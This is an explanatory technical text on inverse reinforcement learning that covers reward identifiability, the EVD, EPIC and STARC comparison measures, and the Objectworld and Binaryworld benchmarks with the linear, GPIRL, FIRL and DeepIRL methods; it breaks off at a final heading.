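In the standard grid benchmarks, the reward depends on the cell and not on the action, which removes most of the ambiguity. For a MaxEnt demonstrator, Cao and colleagues give conditions under which the complete policy determines such a reward up to a constant. Either the moves must be deterministic or there must be enough actions with different effects. In both cases, all states must also be linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one move from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them.

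A low expected value difference does not always mean that the true reward was found. Suppose a board has an even number of rows and columns and wraps around at the edges, so that every move takes the agent to a different cell. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, the agent alternates between black and white. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every black cell and subtracting 1 from that of every white cell does not change the agent's behaviour, because the changes cancel over each pair of steps that begins on black. They no longer always cancel if the agent can remain in the same cell, either through a "stay" action or because an ordinary edge blocks its move.

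Objectworld's grid has both, and its five actions have different enough effects. A complete MaxEnt policy would therefore determine its true reward up to a constant, even though that reward isn't linear in the supplied features. But the learner is never given a complete policy. The largest demonstration set that Levine and colleagues used had 128 paths of eight steps, which record 1,024 actions on a grid of 1,024 cells.

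The same result applies to the row of three cells. A complete MaxEnt policy would distinguish the reward of 0.5, 0 and 1 from the true one, but both have an EVD of 0. So a low EVD can hide an error that could have been corrected using the demonstrations.

### A grid with three weights

Describing the reward by a few features reduces the number of unknowns, but the behaviour may still fail to determine all the weights. An example is the 8 by 8 grid in EconIRL's *Gridworld navigation* (2026), a documentation page for software that compares IRL methods with methods from econometrics. The agent starts in the top left corner and moves without slipping towards an absorbing goal in the bottom right. It has five actions, including staying put, and a discount factor of 0.95. The true reward is linear in three features:

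- a step feature, which is 1 everywhere except at the goal and has a weight of −0.1
- a goal feature, which is 1 if the chosen move reaches the goal and has a weight of 10
- a distance feature, which is the number of steps to the goal divided by 16 and in effect has a weight of −0.1

The three features are linearly independent across the grid, so a table of the true rewards would determine all three weights. But a demonstrator chooses between actions within a cell, where the step and distance features are the same for every action. The goal feature differs between actions only in cells next to the goal, so differences in immediate reward identify just the goal feature's weight. EconIRL concludes that the other two features drop out of every choice probability.

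That conclusion is too strong, because actions also differ in where they lead. A move towards the goal reduces the distance feature at the next step, so the distance weight affects the demonstrator's choices through future rewards. EconIRL's *Reward Projection and Feature Rank* notes this effect and calls the test on immediate contrasts sufficient but not generally necessary.

Cao and colleagues' formula implies that two sets of weights produce the same choices only if their rewards differ by v(s) − γv(s′) for some v. In a cell that isn't next to the goal, none of the three features depends on the action, so v must be equal in all the cells that the agent can reach from there. This holds from cell to cell, so v is the same everywhere outside the goal. The two rewards can therefore differ only by a constant in cells away from the goal. Changing the distance weight would make the difference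 vary with distance, so the choices determine that weight.

The remaining ambiguity is between the step weight and the goal weight. If the agent receives the goal bonus once, on arrival, changing the step weight from −0.1 to 0.1 and the bonus from 10 to 13.8 leaves every choice probability the same, because the discounted total reward of every path that starts outside the goal rises by exactly 4, whatever its length. (If the agent receives the bonus at every step it spends in the goal, as the printed formula implies, the bonus has to rise by 0.19 instead.) A learner could therefore conclude that the agent is rewarded for each step, when the true reward penalises every step.

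The choices in principle determine two independent combinations of the three weights, but the distance weight is also hard to estimate in practice. The demonstrator's choices are noisy, and moving one step closer to the goal changes the next reward by only 0.1/16, or about 0.006.

EconIRL ran each method three times on paths from 500 simulated agents. The nested fixed point method from econometrics solves the MDP for each candidate reward and picks the reward that makes the observed choices most likely. Its choice probabilities came within 0.0004 of the true ones. The results omit its estimated weights because the data do not determine them separately. A causal version of MaxEnt did much worse, at a distance of 0.36, and its policy collapsed in one run. The documentation suggests its search can drift in directions that the data do not determine.

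### Testing the learned reward on new boards

Differences between rewards with zero EVD may not matter if the agent only acts on the board where it learned, but they do matter when the reward has to predict or guide behaviour elsewhere. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an economic version of this problem. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little to predict the effect of a lower one from past data. Economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate other tax rates. Preferences that merely reproduced the owners' past choices could have led to wrong predictions for those rates.

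Gleave and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that can reach three states. The user prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but the agent has learned to prefer the third to the second. It correctly goes to the first state as long as that state is available. If the first state becomes unreachable, the agent goes to the third, which the user likes least.

A transfer test checks for such errors by scoring the learned reward on newly generated boards. Suppose that A is a red cell, B a white one and C a green one, and that the learner assigns its rewards of 0.89, 0 and 1 to these colours. On the original board the EVD is 0. With a second white cell between red and green, an agent on red expects 8.9 from staying and 0.89 + 0.9³ × 10 = 8.18 from walking to green under the learned reward, so it stays and loses 7.29 of true value.

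Levine and colleagues evaluated each learned reward on the board where it was learned and on four other random boards, and repeated each test eight times. They expected a method that had picked the wrong features to fail on the new boards even if it did well on the original one. For example, a learner might explain the demonstrations on one board by closeness to an object that happens to be in the right place, even though its colour plays no part in the true reward. That explanation stops working on boards where the objects are in different places.

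The new boards differ only in the placement of the objects. The grid size, number of colours, features, actions, slip probability, discount factor and the rule behind the true reward stay the same. A good transfer score is therefore evidence that the learned reward works on other boards of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that it would work if the agent's moves had different effects.

Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards on a 3 by 3 grid, Path and Cliff, that have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds. That policy crosses the grid along the middle row. If the agent may slip, the optimal policy for Cliff takes the top row instead, where the agent receives a penalty of 1 but is less likely to fall into a cell with a penalty of 4. A test on boards without slipping would never distinguish the two rewards, however many layouts it included.

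### Comparing rewards directly

One way to avoid this dependence on the test boards is to compare the learned reward with the true one directly. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because equivalent rewards can have very different numbers. Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which first removes the effect of shaping and then measures correlation. The first step replaces each reward R by

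C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′) ]

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. Any shaping term cancels out of this expression. If ρ is the correlation between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of moves, the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones, and changes of scale don't affect it.

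If the reward depends only on the current state, the converted reward is γ times the amount by which the reward of the next cell exceeds the average. In the row of three cells, with equal weight on every combination of cell and action, the reward of 0, 0 and 0.01 has an EPIC distance of 0 from the true reward. With a reward of 0.5 in A the distance is 0.26, and with 0.89 it is 0.46, although both rewards have an EVD of 0. Raising the reward in A from 0.99 to 1.01 leaves the distance at about 0.50 but increases the EVD from 2.7 to 5.7. EPIC therefore measures how far apart the rewards are even when the optimal policy is the same, but it doesn't measure how much value is lost on a particular board because of the difference. For Path and Cliff, the distance is 0.27.

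Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards limits how much return is lost by following the policy that is optimal for the learned reward, even under different transitions. The limit is proportional to the distance, with a factor that can reach the number of states squared times the number of actions when every combination of state, action and next state gets equal weight. For a 32 by 32 grid with five actions, this is about 5.2 million. The guarantee is therefore useful when the distance is close to zero but has little practical use at ordinary distances.

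Their experiments give more practical support. In a continuous maze where an agent has to go around a wall, they trained new policies on rewards learned by several methods. Two rewards from an adversarial IRL method had large EPIC distances of 0.57 and 0.78 from the true reward, and policies trained on them did badly, with returns of about −27 and −31, compared with −5 for the true reward. The policies that the IRL method had trained alongside these rewards performed well, at about −5, so scoring only those policies would have missed the fault in the rewards. EVD avoids this problem because it first computes a new optimal policy for the learned reward.

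EPIC depends on which moves are included in the comparison. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matches the true one except near a distant false goal, where it gives more reward than at the true goal. When they sampled moves from an agent acting at random, which rarely reached the false goal, the distance was only 0.017. When they mixed in moves from an expert, the agent reached the false goal more often and the distance rose to 0.40. Another risk is that EPIC can evaluate a learned reward on moves that never occurred in training, where the reward's values may be inaccurate, according to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022).

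STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) takes the transitions of a given environment into account. Skalse and colleagues convert each reward to a standard form that also ignores how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes. They then bring both rewards to the same scale and measure the distance between them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that a distance near 0 means the two rewards rank policies in almost the same order, and a distance near 1 means they rank them in almost the opposite order.

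STARC bounds, from above and below, the worst loss that could result from switching to a policy that the learned reward ranks higher. The bounds cover all pairs of policies, not only the optimal ones. With 0.89 in A, for example, they would cover the 4.74 lost by giving up the back-and-forth plan for the trip to A, a loss that EVD does not measure. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC guarantees neither bound when the loss is defined this way.

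STARC is precise, but only for the environment it is computed on. The logarithmic reward from the row of three cells has a STARC distance of 0 from the true reward, because the two rank all policies on the original board in the same order. It still fails when left and right are swapped, and its EPIC distance is 0.35. STARC gives stronger guarantees about performance on a known board, while EPIC is closer to what a test under new transitions would measure.

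Both groups object to scoring rewards through policies partly because training a policy takes a lot of computation and may fail for reasons unrelated to the reward. Neither problem arises on a small grid with an exact solver, so EVD is still a sensible score there if readers take it as a measure of lost value. Since the true reward is known, researchers can also report a direct distance between it and the learned reward with little extra work.

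### Uncertainty about the reward and loss from acting on it

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that starts with a probability distribution over possible rewards and updates it after each demonstration. The learner chooses the cell from which the expert demonstrates. The experiments measure the learner's remaining uncertainty about the reward separately from the true value its policy loses. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the distribution and lost value by the regret, which corresponds to EVD.

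A learner can choose the best action without knowing the true reward. For example, it may consider it equally likely that one action in a state earns 5 or 7, and know that the other earns 1. More demonstrations could settle whether the first action earns 5 or 7, but they would not improve the policy, because that action is better either way. They would help identify the reward, but a learner that only needs to act well should ask about something else.

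Bajgar and colleagues found this split on a 10 by 10 grid where every cell had its own random reward and the agent could start in only two places. One method chose questions to find costly errors in the policy, and gave more weight to cells that the agent would visit often. By the 50th question, its policy had no regret, while a method that chose questions to learn as much as possible about the reward still had some. The weighting by visits seems to explain the difference, because without it the policy-focused method did about as well as the reward-focused one.

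On an 8 by 8 grid where the agent could start in any cell, the two objectives nearly coincided, and each method did about equally well on both measures. The starting cells are a likely reason the two experiments differed, though the demonstrator was also noisier in this one. An agent with only two starting points can ignore much of the board, so errors in the rewards there don't hurt its performance. When it can start anywhere, an error in almost any region can lead to a bad first move.

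## How does Objectworld work, and why do linear methods fail on it?

In the linear gridworlds, experimenters such as Abbeel and Ng made the true reward a weighted sum of the features they gave the learner. In Objectworld, the learner also receives the features that determine the reward, but the reward combines two of them in a way that no weighted sum can reproduce.

### The board and its reward

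Levine and colleagues scatter objects at random over a grid of N by N cells. Every object has an inner and an outer colour, each one of C possible colours. The agent can step in any of the four compass directions or stay put, and each action has a 30% chance of moving it in a different, random direction. The true reward depends only on how close a cell is to two of the outer colours:

- It is positive in cells that are within 3 cells of outer colour 1 and also within 2 cells of outer colour 2.
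- It is negative in cells that are within 3 cells of outer colour 1 but not within 2 cells of outer colour 2.
- It is zero everywhere else, including cells that are close to outer colour 2 alone.

The inner colours and any other outer colours are distractors. Levine and colleagues specify only the signs of the rewards, so the examples below use 1 and −1.

The word "within" leaves open whether a distance of exactly 3 counts. Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013), state the rule as distances of less than 3 and less than 2. An object with outer colour 1 then covers the block of five by five cells around it, since the corners of that block are 2.83 cells away in a straight line. An object with outer colour 2 covers a block of three by three. Suppose an object with outer colour 1 is in row 3, column 3, and one with outer colour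 2 is in row 3, column 5. The rewards are then as follows:

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The two blocks overlap in six cells, which are the only ones worth reaching. The other 19 cells of the larger block carry a penalty. An agent that walks to the overlap along row 3 from the left crosses three penalised cells, while one coming from the right crosses none.

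The learner receives the features in one of two forms. With C colours, the continuous form has 2C features, each giving the distance from the cell to the nearest object with a particular inner or outer colour. For the discrete form on an N by N board, Levine and colleagues replace each distance with N yes-or-no features, which record whether it is less than 1, less than 2 and so on up to N. A 32 by 32 board therefore has 4 continuous or 128 discrete features with two colours, and 24 or 768 with twelve. The reward depends on only two of the distances, and in the discrete form on only two of the thresholds. Even with two colours, half of the continuous features are distractors, because the inner colours never affect the reward.

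These features describe what is near a cell, unlike the region indicators of the large gridworld, so a learned reward transfers to new boards.

### Why no weighted sum can express the reward

Let A be 1 in cells close enough to outer colour 1 and 0 elsewhere, and let B do the same for outer colour 2. A linear reward in these two features has the form c + aA + bB. In cells far from colour 2, being near colour 1 lowers the true reward from 0 to −1, so the weight a must be negative. In cells near colour 2, being near colour 1 raises the true reward from 0 to 1, so a must be positive. Since a can't be both, no linear reward in these two features can match the true reward.

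The same argument rules out any additive reward, which is a sum of separate functions, each of a single distance:

r = g(d₁) + h(d₂) + …

If a reward is a sum of separate functions of each distance, with g the function for colour 1, then moving from far to near colour 1 while all other distances stay the same always changes it by g(near) − g(far). In Objectworld, this move changes the true reward by −1 far from colour 2 and by +1 near it, so no additive reward can match both changes, however irregular its functions are. A weighted sum of the 128 discrete features is also additive, because each threshold depends on one distance, so finer thresholds would not help.

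A linear learner can sometimes appear to succeed on a single board by putting weight on a distractor that happens to lie near the rewarded cells, but that weight makes it perform worse on new boards.

If the four combinations of A and B are equally common, the linear reward with the smallest squared error is −0.5 + B:

| Near colour 1 (A) | Near colour 2 (B) | True reward | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
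| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The weight on A is zero because the true reward averages 0 both near colour 1 and away from it. The fit is wrong by 0.5 in every row and explains half of the variance in the true reward. It also gives cells near only colour 2 the same reward as cells near both colours, so an agent that plans with it may stay beside the nearest colour 2 object and receive no reward.

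On real boards the four combinations are not equally common, and the linear fit can then give its highest reward to the wrong cells. Suppose 40% of cells are near colour 1 and 20% are near colour 2, independently of each other. The best linear fit becomes −0.16 − 0.6A + 0.8B. It gives its highest reward, 0.64, to cells near colour 2 alone, where the true reward is 0, and only 0.04 to cells near both colours, where the true reward is 1.

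MaxEnt fits the demonstrated actions rather than a table of rewards, so its weights will differ from these, but it still has to give A a single weight. If that weight is negative, the agent prefers cells near only colour 2 to the truly rewarded ones. If it is positive, the penalised cells get a higher learned reward than empty ground, so the agent has no reason to walk around them.

How much this error lowers the learner's score depends on the layout. Suppose the learned weights are 1 on B and a on A, the discount factor is 0.9, and moves always succeed. An agent stands near colour 2 alone, and the closest cell near both colours is four steps away across empty ground. Staying is worth 10 and leaving is worth 1 + 0.9⁴ × 10(1 + a), so the agent leaves only if a is greater than 0.37. Such a weight makes this decision right, but it also gives every penalised cell a small positive reward. Where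 overlaps are plentiful and can be reached easily without crossing penalties, the mistake may never matter. A linear method can therefore score tolerably on some boards even when the reward isn't linear in the features, as it did with the number of steps to the goal in the row of three cells.

Linear methods also have trouble with continuous features, for the same reason as with the step count on the nine-cell board. The true reward jumps at the thresholds and stays flat elsewhere, and a weighted sum of distances can't do that. Discrete features fix this, because a weight on the indicator for "less than 3" produces a jump at 3. But a linear method still can't represent the interaction between the colours.

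### Making the reward linear again

One additional feature is enough. The product AB equals 1 only in cells near both colours, and

r = −A + 2AB

gives the correct reward in all four cases. With AB among the supplied features, the reward is linear and MaxEnt could represent it exactly.

An experimenter who knows the rule can add this product by hand. Without knowing the rule, the experimenter could add the product of every pair of discrete features, but there are 8,128 such pairs on a board with two colours and 294,528 on a board with twelve. Both numbers are far larger than the board's 1,024 cells. Including products of more than two features makes the list longer still. Choi and Kim note that if a combination can use each of M features as it is, negate it or leave it out, there are up to 3^M combinations, or about 10⁶¹ for 128 features. A practical method has to find the few combinations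 that matter without listing every possible one.

### FIRL builds logical conjunctions

The year before Objectworld appeared, *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduced FIRL, a method for finding such combinations. FIRL takes a large collection of simple features and joins them with "and" to form conjunctions, such as "less than 3 cells from colour 1 and not less than 2 cells from colour 2".

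FIRL alternates between two steps. The optimisation step solves a quadratic program to assign each cell a reward, choosing rewards that agree with the demonstrated actions and stay close to what the current features can express. The fitting step then builds a regression tree for these rewards. The tree splits the cells by yes-or-no questions about the simple features until the cells in each group, called a leaf, have similar rewards. Each leaf corresponds to one conjunction, and the leaves become the features for the next optimisation step.

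On Objectworld, the ideal tree would first test whether the cell is near colour 1. If it isn't, the reward is 0. If it is, the tree would then test whether the cell is also near colour 2, and the reward is 1 if it is and −1 if it isn't. The reward is linear in the three leaves of this tree, with weights of 0, 1 and −1. Because the leaves describe nearby objects, the learner can apply them to any new board where the simple features exist. Levine and colleagues designed the method with this use in mind.

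Building new features is of little use if the learner can't ignore irrelevant ones. In 2010, Levine and colleagues compared FIRL with MMPBoost on a simulated highway. MMPBoost starts from a linear reward and adds decision trees as new features, but has no way to select features. When the expert obeyed the speed rules, the learned policy's feature expectations were 0.025 from the expert's with FIRL and 0.113 with MMPBoost, which was no better than the 0.111 of the linear method that MMPBoost extends. The expert's average speed was 2.41, compared with 2.31 for FIRL and 1.07 for MMPBoost.

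To help MMPBoost, they also initialised it with a single speed feature that they knew to be relevant. Its average speed then matched the expert's at 2.41, but videos showed the car sometimes speeding in the right-hand lane, against the expert's rule. MMPBoost had matched the average speed without learning the combination of lane and speed.

FIRL's own weakness is that it assumes the expert always acts optimally. If a demonstrator in Objectworld once steps out of a rewarded cell by mistake, FIRL searches for a reward that would make that step optimal. It can usually find one because it has hundreds of thresholds to combine.

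### GPIRL learns rewards and relevance together

GPIRL, the Gaussian process method that Levine and colleagues published with Objectworld, assumes that cells with similar features have similar rewards, and it learns which features matter when judging similarity. It uses neither weights nor explicit conjunctions.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. For any set of cells, it treats their rewards as jointly normal random variables. A formula called the kernel determines the covariance between the rewards of two cells i and j, that is, how far they tend to vary together:

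k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = β exp(−½ Σₖ λₖ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)²)

Here xᵢₖ is the value of feature k in cell i, β sets the overall variance of the reward, and λₖ is the relevance of feature k. If λₖ is zero, differences in feature k don't affect how similar two cells are.

Suppose the learner has assigned a relevance of 4 to each of the two thresholds that matter in Objectworld and zero to the other 126. Two cells that agree on both thresholds then have a correlation of 1, regardless of their location or the distractors around them. The correlation is exp(−2), or 0.14, for cells that differ on one threshold and 0.02 for cells that differ on both. The process can therefore learn a nearly separate reward for each of the four combinations of A and B. It can give cells near both colours a reward of 1 and cells near colour 1 alone a reward of −1, because the effect of A can depend on B.

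The relevance numbers also control how far the learner can generalise. If the distractors have a relevance of zero, a demonstration that avoids one penalised cell gives information about all penalised cells on all boards. If 20 irrelevant thresholds also had a relevance of 0.5 each, two penalised cells that differed on all of them would have a correlation of exp(−5), or less than 0.01. The learner would then need separate demonstrations for each kind of surroundings.

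In an ordinary application of Gaussian processes, the function's values at some points are known, and the process fills in the rest. An IRL learner sees actions and never sees a reward. Levine and colleagues therefore treat the rewards at a limited set of points as unknowns and estimate them from the actions, along with β and the relevance numbers. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose the inducing points, which are the feature values at which the learner will estimate rewards directly. Levine and colleagues used those of all cells on the demonstrated paths, plus some random cells.
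2. Guess the rewards u at these points and the kernel's parameters.
3. Interpolate to obtain the reward of every cell, using r = K_ru K_uu⁻¹ u, where K_ru holds the covariances between all cells and the inducing points, and K_uu those among the inducing points.
4. Solve the MDP for r with the soft sweeps of MaxEnt and compute the log-probability of the demonstrated actions.
5. Add the log-probability of u and the parameters under the Gaussian process, then adjust all of them to raise the total and return to step 3.

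Apart from a constant, the term added in step 5 is

−½ uᵀK_uu⁻¹u − ½ log|K_uu| + log P(θ)

where θ stands for the kernel's parameters. The first part penalises rewards that differ between cells that the kernel treats as similar. The second penalises complicated kernels that treat nearly every cell as a special case. The third is a prior, and it includes a penalty of log(λₖ + 1) for each feature, which pushes the relevance of unhelpful features towards zero. The learner therefore weighs its fit to the actions against the simplicity of the reward.

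This term has a defect similar to the zero-reward solution in Ng and Russell's linear program. If all the relevance numbers shrink to zero, the kernel treats all cells as identical, and −½ log|K_uu| grows without limit. In ordinary regression the observed values prevent this, but here the learner can shrink u to zero as well and keep the other terms finite. Without a safeguard, the best solution would ignore every feature and set every reward to zero. To prevent this, Levine and colleagues add a little noise to the positions of the inducing points, so that no two coincide, and a prior that discourages kernels in which one point's reward determines another's.

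Inverting K_uu takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inducing points, so halving that number makes this step eight times faster. In principle, a reward with two constant regions needs only two well-placed points, and by the same reasoning Objectworld needs about four. The learner has to use more in practice because the right locations aren't known in advance.

For continuous features, the kernel above has trouble with sudden jumps, because it favours rewards that change smoothly with distance. Levine and colleagues therefore pass each distance x through an S-shaped function before comparing cells:

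w(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m)/ℓ))

The learner estimates the centre m and the width ℓ for each feature. With m = 3 and ℓ = 0.5, distances of 2 and 4 become 0.12 and 0.88, while 5 and 20 become 0.98 and 1.00. Differences near the threshold therefore matter far more than differences far from it. This suits Objectworld well, since its reward changes only at one threshold per relevant colour. However, it makes the search for m and ℓ harder. If ℓ becomes small before m is near the right value, small changes to m no longer affect the result, and the search gets stuck. Levine and colleagues had to restart it several times from random values to find a good solution reliably.

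### The 2011 experiment

Levine and colleagues tested the methods on 32 by 32 boards. In one series they used two colours and varied the number of demonstrated paths from 4 to 128, doubling it each time. In the other they kept 32 paths and raised the number of colours from 2 to 12, which adds distractors without changing the rule behind the reward. Every path had eight steps, and the demonstrator followed the MaxEnt model. They scored each learned reward by EVD on the original board and four new ones, with eight repeats. (The poster on which Levine and colleagues presented the work gives ten new boards instead of four.)

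Levine and colleagues mainly compared GPIRL with FIRL, MaxEnt and a version of MaxEnt with a Laplace prior, which pulls the weights of unhelpful features towards zero. They also ran five margin-based methods, including Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, but left them out of the main comparison because the other methods consistently did better.

With 16 or more paths, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that let the agent perform as well as it would with the true one. Sixteen paths record 128 actions, so they can visit at most an eighth of the board's 1,024 cells. The learned rewards also worked on the new boards, and GPIRL maintained its performance as the number of colours rose to 12.

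MaxEnt and FIRL improved with more paths but never caught up with GPIRL. The Laplace prior helped MaxEnt, presumably because it reduced the weights on distractors, but MaxEnt still couldn't represent the interaction. MaxEnt fell further behind with continuous features, where it could represent neither the jumps nor the interaction, while GPIRL was about as accurate as before. On a sample patch of board, GPIRL's reward closely resembled the true one. MaxEnt didn't reproduce the pattern of bonuses and penalties, and FIRL produced an overcomplicated reward under which the demonstrator's mistakes would have been optimal.

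These results are good evidence that linear methods fail when a reward depends on an interaction missing from the features, but weaker evidence about how GPIRL and MaxEnt compare in general. Levine and colleagues chose the tests to be hard for linear methods. They expected MaxEnt to do about as well as GPIRL where good linear features are known, though they add that such features are often hard to guarantee in practice. The paper's comparison doesn't include a run of MaxEnt with the product AB among its features, which would have tested this expectation directly and shown how much of the gap came from that one missing feature.

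### Was noise the reason FIRL did badly?

FIRL can represent Objectworld's reward exactly, so its poor result must have a different explanation from MaxEnt's. Levine and colleagues thought the likely cause was the demonstrator's mistakes, which GPIRL's model allows for and FIRL's doesn't. Their experiment could not separate the effect of those mistakes from the effects of other differences between the methods.

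Choi and Kim later ran FIRL on Objectworld with an expert who made no mistakes. They used paths of 20 steps on ten 32 by 32 boards, each with ten new boards for transfer, and gave each object a single colour. Their method, BNP-FIRL, also builds conjunctions, but it uses a probability distribution over sets of conjunctions and doesn't fix the number of conjunctions in advance. It did better than FIRL and about as well as GPIRL. Since the expert made no mistakes, noise can't be the whole reason for FIRL's difficulties.

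Choi and Kim's explanation lies in the regression tree. Each cell ends up in exactly one leaf, so only one of FIRL's conjunctions can apply to it, whereas BNP-FIRL lets several apply and adds up their weights. FIRL produced 21 features in all. BNP-FIRL needed four:

| Learned weight | Conjunction |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | near colour 1 and near colour 2 |
| −11.53 | near colour 1 and not near colour 2 |
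| −7.29 | near colour 1, not near colour 2 and less than 9 cells from colour 3 |
| 0.51 | at least 9 cells from colour 3 |

Choi and Kim set the true rewards to 1 for the bonus and −2 for the penalty. The learned weights are on a different scale, but the ratio of penalty to bonus can be compared. The true ratio is 2 everywhere. Relative to a neutral cell at the same distance from colour 3, the learned penalty is 2.2 times the bonus in cells less than 9 from colour 3 and 1.3 times the bonus farther away. Colour 3 is a distractor, so BNP-FIRL found the correct rule but attached an irrelevant condition to part of it. A reader can easily see this error in the table, which is an advantage of explicit conjunctions over GPIRL's kernel.

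BNP-FIRL did better than both other methods when the expert took a random action 20% of the time. Choi and Kim suspect that their model of the demonstrator handles noisy behaviour particularly well.

### DeepIRL puts a neural network in place of the kernel

Wulfmeier and colleagues kept the MaxEnt model of the demonstrator and used a neural network to compute the reward. Their DeepIRL takes a cell's features as input, passes them through two hidden layers of rectified linear units and returns a single number. A rectified linear unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result by zero. Two such units are enough for Objectworld's rule:

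r = −max(0, A) + 2 · max(0, A + B − 1)

The second unit is active only if the cell is near both colours, so it computes the product AB that a linear method lacks. The experimenter doesn't have to supply this product, because the network can learn the weights inside its units.

Training follows the same logic as linear MaxEnt. In each round, DeepIRL computes the reward of every cell, solves the MDP and works out how often the modelled demonstrator would visit each cell. It then subtracts these expected visits from the visits in the demonstrations. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, converts these differences into changes to the network's weights:

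change in weights ∝ Σ over cells s of (observed visits − expected visits) · ∂r(s)/∂θ

where θ now stands for the network's weights. If the network is a single weighted sum, ∂r(s)/∂θ is just the list of features in s, and the rule turns into the MaxEnt update, which compares observed and expected feature totals. Linear MaxEnt is therefore the simplest case of DeepIRL.

Wulfmeier and colleagues ran DeepIRL, GPIRL and MaxEnt on 32 by 32 Objectworld boards, with demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. DeepIRL and GPIRL both approximated the reward much better than MaxEnt did. GPIRL did well with few demonstrations, while DeepIRL needed more to reach the same EVD. This was true with both continuous and discrete features. A plausible reason is that GPIRL's prior favors rewards that depend on few features and are similar in similar cells, and Objectworld's rewards have both properties.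 DeepIRL's network, which has a mild penalty on large weights, has to learn more of this from the data.

Tests with more distractors support the same conclusion. Both methods performed well, but DeepIRL overfitted slightly more as the number of distractors grew. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute this to the network's capacity to fit irrelevant detail and suggest additional regularisation, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training. They describe these results only in words, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

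They argue that DeepIRL's need for more demonstrations will not matter for robots that gather data automatically, and that the amount of computation will matter more. GPIRL needs more computation as the reward becomes more complex, because it has to use more inducing points. Once trained, DeepIRL takes the same time to compute a cell's reward however many demonstrations it learned from. Objectworld offers little support for this argument, because its reward needs only a few inducing points and so GPIRL needs little computation. The argument also doesn't apply when people have to provide every demonstration by hand, where GPIRL's ability to learn from 16 short paths is more useful.

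## What does Binaryworld test that Objectworld does not?

In Objectworld, two features determine the reward and the rest are distractors, so a learner has to find the right two and combine them. In Binaryworld, all nine features matter equally, and any one of them alone gives almost no information about the reward.

### The rules

Wulfmeier and colleagues colour every cell of the board red or blue at random. Each cell has nine yes-or-no features, which record the colours in the three-by-three block centred on it. The true reward is positive if exactly four of these nine cells are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. As with Objectworld, the rule specifies only the reward's sign, so the examples below use 1 and −1.

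A small piece of board shows how abruptly the reward changes:

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | blue | red | blue | blue |
| Row 2 | red | blue | red | blue |
| Row 3 | blue | red | red | blue |

The cell in row 2, column 2 has four blue cells in its block and a reward of 1. The cell to its right has five blue cells in its block and a reward of −1. If the cell in row 3, column 3 turned blue, the first reward would fall to −1 and the second would rise to 0.

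Nine cells of two colours can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns. Of these, 126 have exactly four blue cells, 126 have exactly five, and the remaining 260 have a reward of zero. Random colouring makes all the patterns equally likely, so about a quarter of the cells on a board carry the bonus and another quarter the penalty.

### What a linear reward can capture

Let n be the number of blue cells in a block. The rule treats all nine cells alike, so the best linear function gives each of them the same weight and depends only on n. Three quantities determine how well it fits:

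- The variance of n is 9 × ¼ = 2.25, because each cell is blue with probability one half.
- The variance of the reward is 252/512 = 0.492, because its average is 0 and its square is 1 for 252 of the 512 patterns.
- The covariance of n and the reward is (4 × 126 − 5 × 126)/512 = −126/512 = −0.246.

The slope of the best fit is −0.246/2.25 = −0.109, and the share of the variance that it explains is

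(−0.246)² / (2.25 × 0.492) = 0.055

The best linear reward therefore explains about 5.5% of the variance, compared with half in the Objectworld example with four equally common combinations. The fitted reward is 0.49 − 0.109n, where n is the number of blue cells. It is 0.49 for no blue cells, 0.05 for four and −0.05 for five. An agent that plans with this reward goes to the area with the most red cells within reach, where the true reward is usually 0.

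In Objectworld, adding the product of two features made the reward linear. In Binaryworld, adding the products of all 36 pairs of features doesn't improve the fit at all. Swapping red and blue everywhere turns four blue cells into five and so reverses every reward, and products of pairs can't contribute to a function with this symmetry beyond what single features already do. Longer products help slowly:

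| Longest product allowed | Number of terms | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 feature | 9 | 5.5% |
| 2 features | 45 | 5.5% |
| 3 features | 129 | 14.8% |
| 5 features | 381 | 28.9% |
| 7 features | 501 | 50.8% |
| 9 features | 511 | 100% |

Almost half of the variance remains unexplained until the list includes the product of all nine features. An experimenter who knows the rule can replace the long list with two indicators, one for exactly four blue cells and one for exactly five. The reward is then linear in these two features, with weights of 1 and −1.

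### Why similarity misleads a kernel

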